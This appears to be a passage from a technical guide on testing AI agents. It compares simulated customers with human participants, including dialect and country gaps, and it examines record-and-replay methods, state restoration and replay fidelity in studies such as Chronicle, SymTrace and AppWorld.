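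The amount of detail in the agent's replies can also affect how well a simulated user follows its plan. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users 500 long travel-booking plans, with instructions such as to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. They scripted which bookings would succeed, so nearly every departure from the plan was the user's mistake. One simulated user followed 62.8% of the plans correctly when the agent reported only whether a task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the agent also repeated the details of each attempt. The repeated details gave the user a record of what it had already tried.

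A developer could easily misread a result like this, because a new prompt that shortens the agent's replies might lower its score even if its actions are just as good. A single refund is much easier for the user to handle than these plans, which took 11 to 38 steps, but some customer-service tasks involve several orders and fallback requests.

Teja and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model playing the user record, before every reply, what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. Averaged over five styles of assistant, the share of plans followed correctly rose from 80.0% to 93.5%, and the standard deviation between styles fell from 12.4 points to 2.0. With a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, the same record-keeping lowered the share from 25.2% to 16.8%.

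These scores measure whether a simulated user follows its instructions, not whether it resembles a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies that resemblance by replacing the simulator with people.

### Deciding whose failure it was

When the user is free to improvise, a failure could be the agent's fault or the user's, and the developer has to read the conversation to find out which. A fixed script removes improvisation, so a failure is much easier to attribute to the agent as long as the conversation stays on the script. Once the agent says something the script's author didn't foresee, a failure may only mean that the script was too narrow. In the two-kettle task, the fixed script fails the better agent every time, so averaging over more runs would only make the wrong result look more certain.

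Question-answer users have a practical advantage here, because the harness can detect when a question has no match and mark the run as inconclusive, unless the agent clearly broke a rule. Suppose that 70 of 100 runs pass, 10 fail and 20 are inconclusive. The pass rate with a user who could answer everything is then probably between 70% and 90%. Dropping the 20 inconclusive runs and reporting 87.5% (70 of 80) would be misleading, because the agent may do worse in conversations that raise unusual questions. It would also make comparisons unfair, since an agent that asks more questions would have more runs dropped.

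The developer can narrow the range by reading the 20 conversations and adding answers to the reasonable questions. Runs with a free user also show which questions to add, because the conversation isn't restricted. Each new answer changes the test, so the developer has to rerun the old version of the agent before comparing its score with the new version's.

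## How simulated users compare with people

An agent may do well in a test only because its simulated customer is easier to deal with than a real one. To check this, researchers have to replace the simulated customer with people while keeping the tasks and the agent the same. Two 2026 studies did this with τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but all their simulated customers were language models. The best evidence on rule-based customers comes from older contests between dialogue systems.

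### 451 people in the customer's role

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covers 165 retail and airline tasks. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants read a task's instructions, played the customer in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2, and then answered a survey about it. Three people did each task. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

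They compared the customers on four measures of behaviour. Each measure averages several counts taken from the customer's messages, such as these:

| Measure | Example of a count | People | A simulator | Best simulator's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 60.8 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% (GPT-5-mini) | 88.9 | 97.9 |
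| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 83.1 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 88.1 | 93.5 |

If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A simulator scores 100 on a measure if its value matches people's, and 67 if its value is twice or half theirs. GPT-4o scores 7 on short messages, which make up 1% of its messages and 29% of people's. People's scores come from comparing groups of participants with each other, so they show roughly how close a good simulator could get.

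These measures are crude. The researchers detect most behaviours by matching words and patterns, and the fourth measure counts phrases such as "on second thought" whether or not the agent has just made an error. They also compare averages, so a simulator whose customers are all mildly polite could match a population in which some people are very polite and others are rude.

The calibration error measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bins by how often the agent succeeds on them, averaged over all the simulators. If bin b has n_b of the N tasks, and the agent's success rate there is s_b with the simulator and h_b with people, then

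ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |s_b − h_b|

Suppose 60 of 100 tasks are easy and the agent passes 90% of them with the simulator and 80% with people. On the 40 hard tasks, it passes 30% with the simulator and 45% with people. The overall success rate is 66% either way, but the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points. In the study, the calibration error between groups of people was 8.1 points, so we can't expect a simulator to reach zero.

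The User-Sim Index combines everything into one number:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (100 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 are the behaviour scores, and Eval is how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7. Stronger models didn't reliably do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, so newer models may not have closed the gap.

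The index is a poor guide for a developer who only wants an accurate success rate. GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points and GPT-5.1's was 17.2, yet GPT-5.1 ranked higher on the index because it behaved more like a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as people's, but it scored only 60.3 on the index.

### Customers who make it easy

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its 495 conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The margin of error on the human figure is about four points, so chance can't explain the largest gap, though that gap comes from the simulator with the highest success rate of the 31.

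The researchers think the simulators create an "easy mode" by being cooperative and giving information early. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said straight away that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages, compared with the person's eight. In an airline task, when the agent looked up the wrong booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

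This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it in isolation. The study did test a possible fix on 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% in people, and emotional ones became rarer. The calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Making a simulator more human in some respects therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate success rate.

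There is some evidence of the same behaviour outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users, on travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. People usually worked through a plan step by step, whereas simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The two groups were less closely matched than in the τ-bench study, because the simulated users talked only to GPT models and the people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

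### Participants in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and used an agent built on GPT-4o. Before bringing in any people, they compared four simulators on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. Over three runs each, the agent succeeded an average of 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The difference of almost 9 points is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, though these were the lowest and highest results of the four. A team that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake the resulting increase for an improvement in its agent.

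Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks for the human study. They ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of passes, from zero to five. Each participant did four of the 18 tasks.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. When working with people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on those it had passed three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

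How the tasks were chosen explains some of this. Any error in a simulated rate of 0% makes it too low, and any error in a rate of 100% makes it too high. A task with a true pass rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the 0% tasks probably failed all five runs by chance. When the 18 tasks were rerun with a less polite simulator, 11 moved to a different difficulty level. The new prompt may have caused some of those moves, but chance surely caused others. A fairer comparison would have used the first five runs to choose the tasks and new runs to measure the simulated success rate.

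### Who the simulator fits

The participants in the United States were either White people who mostly used Standard American English or Black people who mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent did markedly worse with the second group:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
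| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Participants from the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34, and the differences between countries were not significant.

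The simulated success rate on these tasks was 50.0%, which is almost exactly the average for Standard American English speakers but about 11 points above the average for AAVE speakers. The agent called the right tool with the wrong arguments in 39.0% of tasks for AAVE speakers and 25.2% for Standard American English speakers. That could mean it misunderstood the AAVE speakers' messages, but the study doesn't show which features of the messages caused the errors. It also can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, because every AAVE speaker was Black and every Standard American English speaker was White.

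Seshadri and colleagues described the customer's background to the simulator with a typical name and a home city. This reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans and barely changed it for Nigerians.

### Does simulation inflate success?

In the larger study, most simulators inflated the agent's success rate. In the smaller one, the agent's overall success rate was only 4.8 points higher with simulated users than with American participants. The simulated rate was 50.0% because the study picked equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty level. Four later sets of simulated runs on the same tasks, with slightly different prompts, gave rates between 46.7% and 55.6%, so a different prompt or luck could produce a gap of this size.

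The two results are compatible because a simulator can inflate an agent's success rate on average and still deflate it on some hard tasks. Calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't distinguish inflation from deflation. Together, the studies are decent evidence that general-purpose simulators tend to inflate success relative to American participants. The evidence that they deflate it on hard tasks is weaker because of how the second study chose its tasks.

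Both studies compare simulators with people acting as customers, who have to remember someone else's instructions instead of pursuing their own goals. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% with the simulator. Some participants may have overlooked part of their instructions, which would make the human success rate too low. On the other hand, participants had no money at stake in the purchases, so they had less reason than real customers to get angry or give up. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also discarded conversations that a language model judged to be poor role-play. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, and the discarded conversations may have included some of the more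 difficult customers.

Each study had people talk to only one agent, so neither can show whether a simulator ranks agents correctly. Stronger models have also since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. A newer agent might cope better with terse or confused customers, which would narrow the gap.

### Rule-based customers against people

Researchers did test this with earlier dialogue systems. *Results of the Multi-Domain Task-Completion Dialog Challenge* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) reports on a contest to build a tourist information assistant. The simulated user had an agenda like the one Schatzmann and colleagues designed, and it worded its messages with templates. A small trained model interpreted the assistant's replies. Each system had 500 conversations with this user and at least 100 with crowd workers.

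Tests with the simulated user and with people ranked 44 of the 55 pairs of teams in the same order. But the team that came first with people had come fifth in simulation. Its system was built on GPT-2, an early language model trained on far more text than the other systems, and people rated it far above the others for understanding them. The winner in simulation, which relied mostly on rules, scored 88.8% there but 65.8% with people. Li and colleagues suspect that their simulated user was too restricted to the existing dataset.

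The contest ran again the following year with a similar simulated user, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9*, describe. This time, 36 of 45 pairs came out in the same order, 8 were reversed and one was a tie. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, ran a smaller comparison of five systems with 100 crowd workers per system. Each of these sources contains a striking reversal:

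| Comparison | System | Success with simulated user | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest | Team 7 | 56.6% | 25.8% |
| | Team 11 | 34.8% | 36.5% |
| 2021 contest | Team 4 | 89.8% | 60.3% |
| | Team 7 | 57.8% | 72.3% |
| Takanobu and colleagues | System 13 | 40.4% | 14% |
| | System 6 | 27.8% | 27% |

A rule-based user can therefore understate success as well as overstate it, although overstating it was more common. Team 7's rise in 2021 is hard to explain, but it may be partly because people couldn't check its answers. They judged 82.6% of its conversations successful, but only 62.0% passed when the organisers looked up the answers in the database. Its final figure is the average of the two. Even on the stricter figure, it beat team 4 by more than 10 points, and the organisers say the size of the discrepancy remains unclear.

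Participants in the τ-bench study judged 71% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. The study interprets this as a sign that the check misses what customers care about. That may well be right, but customers also can't see whether the agent wrote the right thing into the database, so an evaluation that uses people instead of simulated customers still needs an oracle.

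Takanobu and colleagues found a moderate correlation between simulated and human results, mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, and recommend simulation for the early stages of development. That recommendation seems about right, because these simulated users were good at separating very strong systems from very weak ones but unreliable when systems were closer in quality.

### What applies to scripts

Some weaknesses of language-model customers are likely to be worse in scripted ones. A scripted customer never gets angry unless the script includes angry messages, and its wording is the same in every run. The order of topics is another problem with scripts. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that agenda-based users often planned to raise topics in a different order from the people in recorded conversations.

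A script makes it easier to avoid giving too much information too early. A scripted user built from question-answer pairs can hold back the order number until the agent asks for it, and the developer can make each reply as short as they like. The developer can also copy the wording of real customers, using a message like "Daiki Johnson 80273".

The 9-point swing between simulator models doesn't apply to scripted users, because a script contains no model to change. The calibration errors don't apply either, because they are specific to particular models and prompts. Two people might still write very different customers, but each customer stays the same once its script is written.

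The results for different groups of speakers also matter for scripted users, although none of these studies tested them. The refund agent's scaffold accepts only a bare "yes" as confirmation. Suppose 90% of one group of customers reply to a quote that way, but only 60% of another group do, because more of them write "yeah" or "go ahead". With a script that always replies "yes", the agent would score 100% for both groups. The developer could add scripts with the other replies, preferably taken from real conversations with each group, and see that the confirmation check rejects them.

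### Comparing two agents with the same simulated user

Developers often don't need the exact success rate and only want to know which of two agents is better. If both agents face the same simulated customer, an error that affects them equally cancels out. Let s be an agent's success rate with the simulated user, h its success rate with people, and b = s − h the simulator's bias for that agent. For agents A and B,

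s_A − s_B = (h_A − h_B) + (b_A − b_B)

Simulated users rank two agents correctly unless their bias favors the worse agent by more than the real difference between the two. In the 2021 contest, the bias was +29.5 points for team 4 and −14.5 for team 7. That 44-point difference turned team 4's real deficit of 12 points into a simulated lead of 32.

The biases are most likely to be similar when A and B are versions of one agent and the change between them barely affects conversation, such as a faster way to look up orders. They can differ a lot if the agents handle customers differently, so a fixed simulated user makes the comparison repeatable but not necessarily fair. In the two-kettle task, if the simulated customer always starts with the order number, an agent that asks which kettle the customer means and one that guesses get the same score, but the agent that asks would do better with people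 who just write "my kettle".

A ranking is also suspect if the developers of one agent tuned it against the simulated user. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) warns that dialogue systems trained too closely on one simulator may do badly with another simulator or with people. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) cites an earlier test by Schatzmann and Young in which better automatic scores didn't guarantee better results with real users. Testing with a second, differently built simulator can expose this tuning, but both simulators may differ from people in the same ways.

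*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking the ranking by having people try the agents on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The closer the agents' success rates, the more human conversations this check takes. With success rates near 50%, the usual sample-size formula gives about 100 conversations per agent to detect a 20-point difference reliably, and about 400 for 10 points. A two-point difference would take almost 10,000 per agent, so few teams will be able to confirm such a small improvement with people.

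## Recorded runs and the state a replay must restore

Stub planners and scripted users contain only what their developers thought of. A developer can instead save a run in which a live model served a real customer, then replay it by running the agent again with the saved answers. Replays are most useful after a failure in production, because the recording contains the odd sequence of events that caused it. A fresh run with a live model may never produce that sequence again.

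For example, `confirm_first` and `skip_quote` both miss a faulty confirmation check that ignores the refund amount. If the live model quotes $40 on order A17, gets a "yes" and then refunds $45, a recording of that run contains the request that exposes the bug.

### Full and partial replay

A recorder only has to save what happened at the points where a second run could differ. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) calls these points boundaries. They are model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, in which the program chooses the next step.

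The recording tool Chronicle saves the input and output of each boundary, along with details such as the model version. It numbers the calls, so the third call to a model named `agent` becomes `agent[3]`. Developers have to mark the boundaries in their code, and any boundary they miss runs live during the replay without warning.

In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, and only the code between the boundaries runs. In a partial replay, which Chawla and Koul call "cut-point replay", the developer chooses some boundaries to run live, usually because their code has changed. The rest still come from the recording. A minimal version looks like this:

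```
class Replayer:
    def __init__(self, record, live):
        self.record = record      # saved requests and results
        self.live = live          # names of the boundaries to run for real
        self.count = Counter()

    def call(self, name, request, real_function):
        self.count[name] += 1
        if name in self.live:
            return real_function(request)
        saved = self.record[name, self.count[name]]   # error if there is none
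        if saved.request != request:
            raise StaleRecording(name)
        return saved.result
```

To test a fix for the $45 refund, the developer runs the three tools live on a test database and replays the recorded messages from the model and the customer. With the old check, the agent pays $45 again and the test fails. With the corrected check, the scaffold rejects the request and the test passes.

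A full replay can't show whether the check has been fixed. The check runs inside the tool call, which a full replay skips. The agent gets the recorded result, "refund issued", with either version.

### When a recorded answer goes stale

A recorded model answer is a reply to one particular prompt. In the product formula for a run, it is a single draw from π(aₜ | hₜ), the distribution over the planner's next action given the history so far. If the history changes, the model would draw from a different distribution, and the recording contains no samples from that distribution.

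In the refund test, this happens as soon as the fix works. The recorded run ended with "Your refund is on its way" because the refund had gone through. Now the tool returns an error. A live model might apologise or try again with $40, but the recording contains only the old message. The developer can end the test at the rejection or run the last model call live.

Editing the prompt makes even more of a recording stale. If the shop adds "offer store credit first" to its policy, every recorded model answer predates the instruction. A replay that serves those answers may still pass, but it doesn't show whether the model would follow the new policy.

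A harness can detect stale answers by comparing new requests with the recorded ones. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, a replay system for teams of agents that share a task. Before SymTrace returns a saved result, it compares the position and content of the request with the record, and it stops at the first mismatch. Chronicle's looser check raises an error if a recorded boundary runs more or fewer times than before, but it misses calls that come in a different order, and counting calls can't detect a reworded prompt.

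Strict matching also has a drawback. Correcting a typo in the refund policy would invalidate every recording that includes that policy, and the team might not be able to get the same incident from a live model again. A test of tool code can reasonably keep the old answers after a harmless prompt edit, as long as nobody treats the result as a test of the prompt.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly recordings go stale when the model changes. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, worked on software bugs from SWE-bench Verified at temperature zero. After one model had finished a task, Gonuguntla went back to points 30% and 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment there and let either the same model or the other one continue. The table gives the share of the remaining recorded actions that the new run repeated before it first differed:

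| Recorded model | Model that continued | From the 30% point | From the 70% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 27% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 3% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B | 74% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 8% | 39% |

When the other model took over at the 30% point, about three quarters of the runs differed at the first action. In the same-model rows, which measure how much runs differ without a change of model, Qwen3-4B repeated only 27% of its own remaining actions, so much of the mismatch in its recordings came from the serving software.

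Gonuguntla also tried to predict from recordings whether switching models would lead to a correct fix, using the result of the second model's own complete run on the same bug as the prediction. In five cases, either the prediction or the real result was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. There were very few such cases because the models solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks on their own. The results on actions are much firmer, but they come from switching models, and a small prompt edit may well change the actions less.

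### Chronicle's six incidents

Chawla and Koul tested partial replay on six small incidents. In each one, a model calls a tool, the tool does something unsafe, and the model replies:

| Incident | What went wrong | The fix |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The refund was as large as the order number | A cap on the amount |
| Invoice | The tool sent the wrong currency | A currency check |
| Trade | The tool read a dollar value as a number of shares | A cap on the trade's value |
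| Email | The message went to too many people | A list of allowed recipients |
| Payout | Someone had substituted another account | An account check |
| Deletion | The tool deleted a production file | A block on deletion |

In the trade incident, a request for about $1,000 led to a sale of 1,000 shares worth about $190,000.

Each test replayed the first model call from the recording, then ran the tool and the second model call live. The tests failed on all six faulty tools and passed on all six fixed ones. They also passed after harmless edits, including 30 rewordings unrelated to safety. A baseline that stubbed every boundary failed on the faulty tool, the fixed tool and the harmless edit because it always returned the recorded unsafe result.

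The same people created the incidents, fixes and tests, so these results mainly confirm that the mechanism works. As a harder check, Chawla and Koul made 192 mutants of the fixed tools, each with a small change such as replacing > with ≥ or altering a constant. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the fixed tool. Partial replay killed 51 of the 192, and stubbing every boundary killed none.

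None of the 141 survivors let the recorded unsafe action through. Of these, 110 didn't change the tool's behaviour on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have killed them. The other 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. Partial replay killed 62% of the 82 mutants that did change the tool's behaviour on the recorded input.

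The 110 matter more to a developer than that last result suggests. Suppose a refund tool has a cap of $100, and the recorded request was for $1,700. If someone raises the cap to $1,000 by mistake, the tool still blocks the recorded request and the test still passes, because the recording covers only one input. The developer could copy the recording and change the amount to $99 and $101, which would make it close to a hand-written plan.

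The baseline was also bound to score zero, because a test that never runs the tool can't detect changes to the tool's code. An ordinary unit test that passes the recorded arguments straight to the tool would have been a stronger baseline, since it would run the same guard and should kill many of the same mutants. Partial replay also tests the rest of the agent, including how the scaffold delivers the arguments and what the model does after a rejection.

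Chronicle's benchmark can't show much about the model's reaction, though, because every model boundary in it was simulated, including the second model call, a fixed program that ran "live". Twenty full replays of the suite produced no differences, as expected without a real model. The incidents also have no loops or retries. The benchmark doesn't measure how steady these tests would be if a real model wrote the last message.

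Recording added about 23 microseconds per boundary, and with a real model on a laptop, any slowdown was too small to distinguish from normal variation. A company could therefore leave recording on in production, which it would have to do to capture a rare failure. The recordings would contain customers' data, so Chronicle removes secrets before saving a recording.

### A recorded success does not restore the state

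Serving a recorded result is safe if the result depends only on the recorded input. Chawla and Koul name clocks and databases as exceptions. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, an October refund that a developer replays in December will fail unless the harness also sets the clock back.

Tools that write data cause another problem because, as Luan and colleagues point out, returning a stored success message doesn't recreate the object that the original call wrote. In the refund test, a developer might run only `issue_refund` live, because it contains the bug, and replay the recorded result of `quote_refund`. The scaffold would then never store a pending quote. Even the faulty check would reject the $45 refund because the customer hasn't confirmed anything, so the test would pass with the bug still in the code. Tools that share state have to run live together, unless the harness restores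 that state another way.

Luan and colleagues used SymTrace to replay 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They served recorded results up to the step where the failure began, then let the system continue live. This reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% when they restarted the whole task. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. Every step served from the recording matched the original run, so the remaining differences mostly arose in the live steps. In one run, Wikipedia had originally answered a request but rejected it during the replay with a "too many requests" error.

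The advantage of replay grew with the number of steps reused. It was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace reused two or three steps, and 26 points when it reused nine or more. In 71% of the failures, SymTrace could reuse only two or three steps.

A more thorough way to restore state is to start from a fresh environment and rerun the recorded actions. Gonuguntla did this with 11,702 commands, and 99.99% gave the same return code. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests explanations of why agents failed, requires every tool result to match byte for byte before it changes anything. It then replays the agent's original action as a placebo, to measure how often the agent would have recovered without a correction.

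Repeating actions is less reliable when the agent clicks through a graphical interface, because a window that opens slightly late can put the replay out of sync. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tries each replay up to three times and excludes the cases that still fail, but the runs that are hardest to replay may also be unusual in other ways.

### The position of the random generator

Saving a snapshot of the environment avoids repeating the actions, but the snapshot can be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no model could add variation.

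For each of 24 states, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of the snapshot with the same random seed. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The original run had already used part of its random sequence before the snapshot, and the snapshot didn't record how much. Once they saved that position as well, every copy matched the original.

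Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault, and neither would checking the final grade, which was the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want studies that rely on replay to publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the original.

### What counts as the same run

How often a replay succeeds also depends on what the harness compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed all 71 failed runs from an archive of a GPT-4o agent working in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. They executed the recorded code again without calling a model. One set of replays used the declared settings, including a random seed of 123, and another also reset the random number generator to 123 before every step.

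Under the strictest comparison, the printed output, the changes to the databases and the grader's verdict all had to match the original, in two separate replays. Liu and Lu then relaxed it:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
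| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap shrinks from 26 runs to four and then to none. In the two looser comparisons, one run never finished, so its result is unknown.

Most of the gap came from login tokens, the temporary passes an app issues when somebody signs in. AppWorld chooses a token's expiry time partly at random, and in 25 of the 29 runs that mismatched under the declared settings, the first difference was in the text giving that time. At least 24 of those 25 runs still ended with the original database changes and verdict. In the other four mismatched runs, the output and verdict matched but stored data differed, including password-reset codes in the simulated phone app.

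A developer who only wants to know whether the recorded actions still lead to a failing grade can compare just the verdicts. If a live model will take over partway through the replay, the printed text matters too, because it becomes part of the model's prompt.

Keeping only the runs that pass a strict comparison can also distort the sample. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only one of the 30 runs with more logins did. None of the 20 runs that used several apps passed, so a study of debugging methods that kept only the replayable runs would have lost all its multi-app tasks. Liu and Lu didn't test whether this would change which method performed best.

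### Identical responses, different stored rows

A replay that passes the strictest comparison can still differ in ways that only show up later. Liu and Lu examined one long run, with 65 steps and 20 logins, that had passed under both settings. The two restored databases also had identical rows. Liu and Lu then made the same extra call in both, requesting a password-reset code for the same email address.

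Both calls succeeded and returned the same message, but the apps stored different rows. The reset code comes from the random generator, which was at a different position in each replay. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same position before the call, the difference disappeared. Either code would work for a user who read it from the email, but if a later recorded step entered the old code, the app would presumably reject it.

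The same two replays also differed in their login tokens, with a more serious effect. Under the declared settings, the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens, but resetting the generator before each step while the simulated clock stood still made them all produce the same one. Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out with the current token and then used the first token to create a playlist. This worked when the tokens were different, but when they were all the same, the logout had cancelled the only valid token and the app refused the request. Resetting the generator made more of the archived runs match, but Liu and Lu don't recommend it as a general way to restore state.

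They also found that exporting the databases after the grader had run, instead of before, cut the number of matches from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. The original data was intact, but the grader had redirected the export code to other copies of some databases. A harness can avoid this by saving the final state before it grades the run.

These results come from one old version of AppWorld and one agent. A check of 12 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard showed no differences, though most of the calls were simple file operations.

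### Deterministic or model-tracked environments

All this work on restoring state assumes that the environment is a program. Some researchers think agents need environments that are as predictable as possible, while others think such environments are too expensive to build.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue for predictable environments that give consistent answers to repeated queries, rank results by relevance alone, let the agent check each result against an independent source, and respond within a stated time. If each step independently returns a correct result with probability δ, a task of k steps succeeds with probability at most δᵏ. A six-step purchase therefore succeeds at most 53% of the time when δ is 0.9, and at most 26% when δ is 0.8.

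That calculation covers only first attempts. If the agent notices each error and can retry the step once, 0.9 becomes 0.99, and the six-step limit rises to 94%. Ding and Wang write mainly about the real marketplaces where agents train and work, so their argument applies only indirectly to test harnesses. They also distinguish correctness from consistency. An environment that always returns the same wrong price replays perfectly and has a δ of zero.

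Chuang and colleagues, by contrast, avoided coding a database for their PayPal benchmark by having a model track its state. The model rereads the whole conversation after every tool call and infers the current state, which the simulated tools use to answer. At the end, another model compares the inferred state with the expected result.

They report that their judge models agree with human experts more than 90% of the time. The detailed results are less clear. Two experts and the judge labelled a sample of 50 conversations, and all three agreed on whether the agent had achieved the goal in 82.7% of them. On whether the simulated user or tools had invented information, they agreed in 94.7%. Agreement among three is harder to reach than agreement between two, so the 90% claim could still hold for the goal, but the paper doesn't give the pairwise figures. (Neither percentage corresponds to a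 whole number of conversations out of 50, which the paper doesn't explain.)

Human reviewers also checked 50 of the inferred states and judged 92% of them correct. If errors were independent, the state would stay correct throughout 66% of runs with five tool calls. The real figure may be higher, because the model rereads the full history at each step and can correct an earlier mistake.

Scores in this benchmark depend on which model judges them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original judge, all five agents' scores fell by 5 to 12 points. The agents' order stayed the same, including in a third set-up where Gemini played every supporting role. This is decent evidence that the benchmark can rank agents whose scores aren't close. But a team can't compare this month's score with last month's if the judge has changed.

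A coded environment is clearly better for replay because a developer can restore its database exactly and run a changed tool on it. A model-tracked environment is more useful early on, when a company wants to try an agent before the tools exist.

Writing the environment as code doesn't guarantee a faithful replay. Chuang and colleagues classify AppWorld as fully deterministic, and Liu and Lu's repeated replays agreed with each other under the same settings. But 29 of the 71 still failed the strictest comparison because the declared settings didn't fully describe how the original runs had used the random generator.

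### Stating what a replay guarantees

Because "replay" can mean so many things, a tool should state which parts it repeats and which it runs again. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agent runs, has several replay modes, each with its own guarantee. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's October 2026 report, *NovaFabric*, lists them:

| Mode | Runs the agent's code again? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | The record, for reading only |
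| Semantic | No | A score for how similar the recorded responses' text is |
| Exact | No | A report on whether the run qualifies for exact repetition |
| Mocked | Yes | A new run with model results, and some tool results, from the recording |
| Intervention | Yes | A new run with chosen results changed |

The stated guarantees are more informative than the names. In this release, "exact" only checks whether the recording has a fixed environment and a seed for every model call, although a developer would probably expect it to repeat the run.

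A guarantee of "no live model calls" doesn't mean that a replay runs offline. In an earlier evaluation, reported in the September paper *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) replayed ten recorded workloads in mocked mode. None of them called a live model, as promised, but only two finished within five minutes. The mode didn't yet serve recorded tool results, so the other eight tried to use real tools and got stuck on network connections. The software's own log had also wrongly listed tool calls as coming from the recording.

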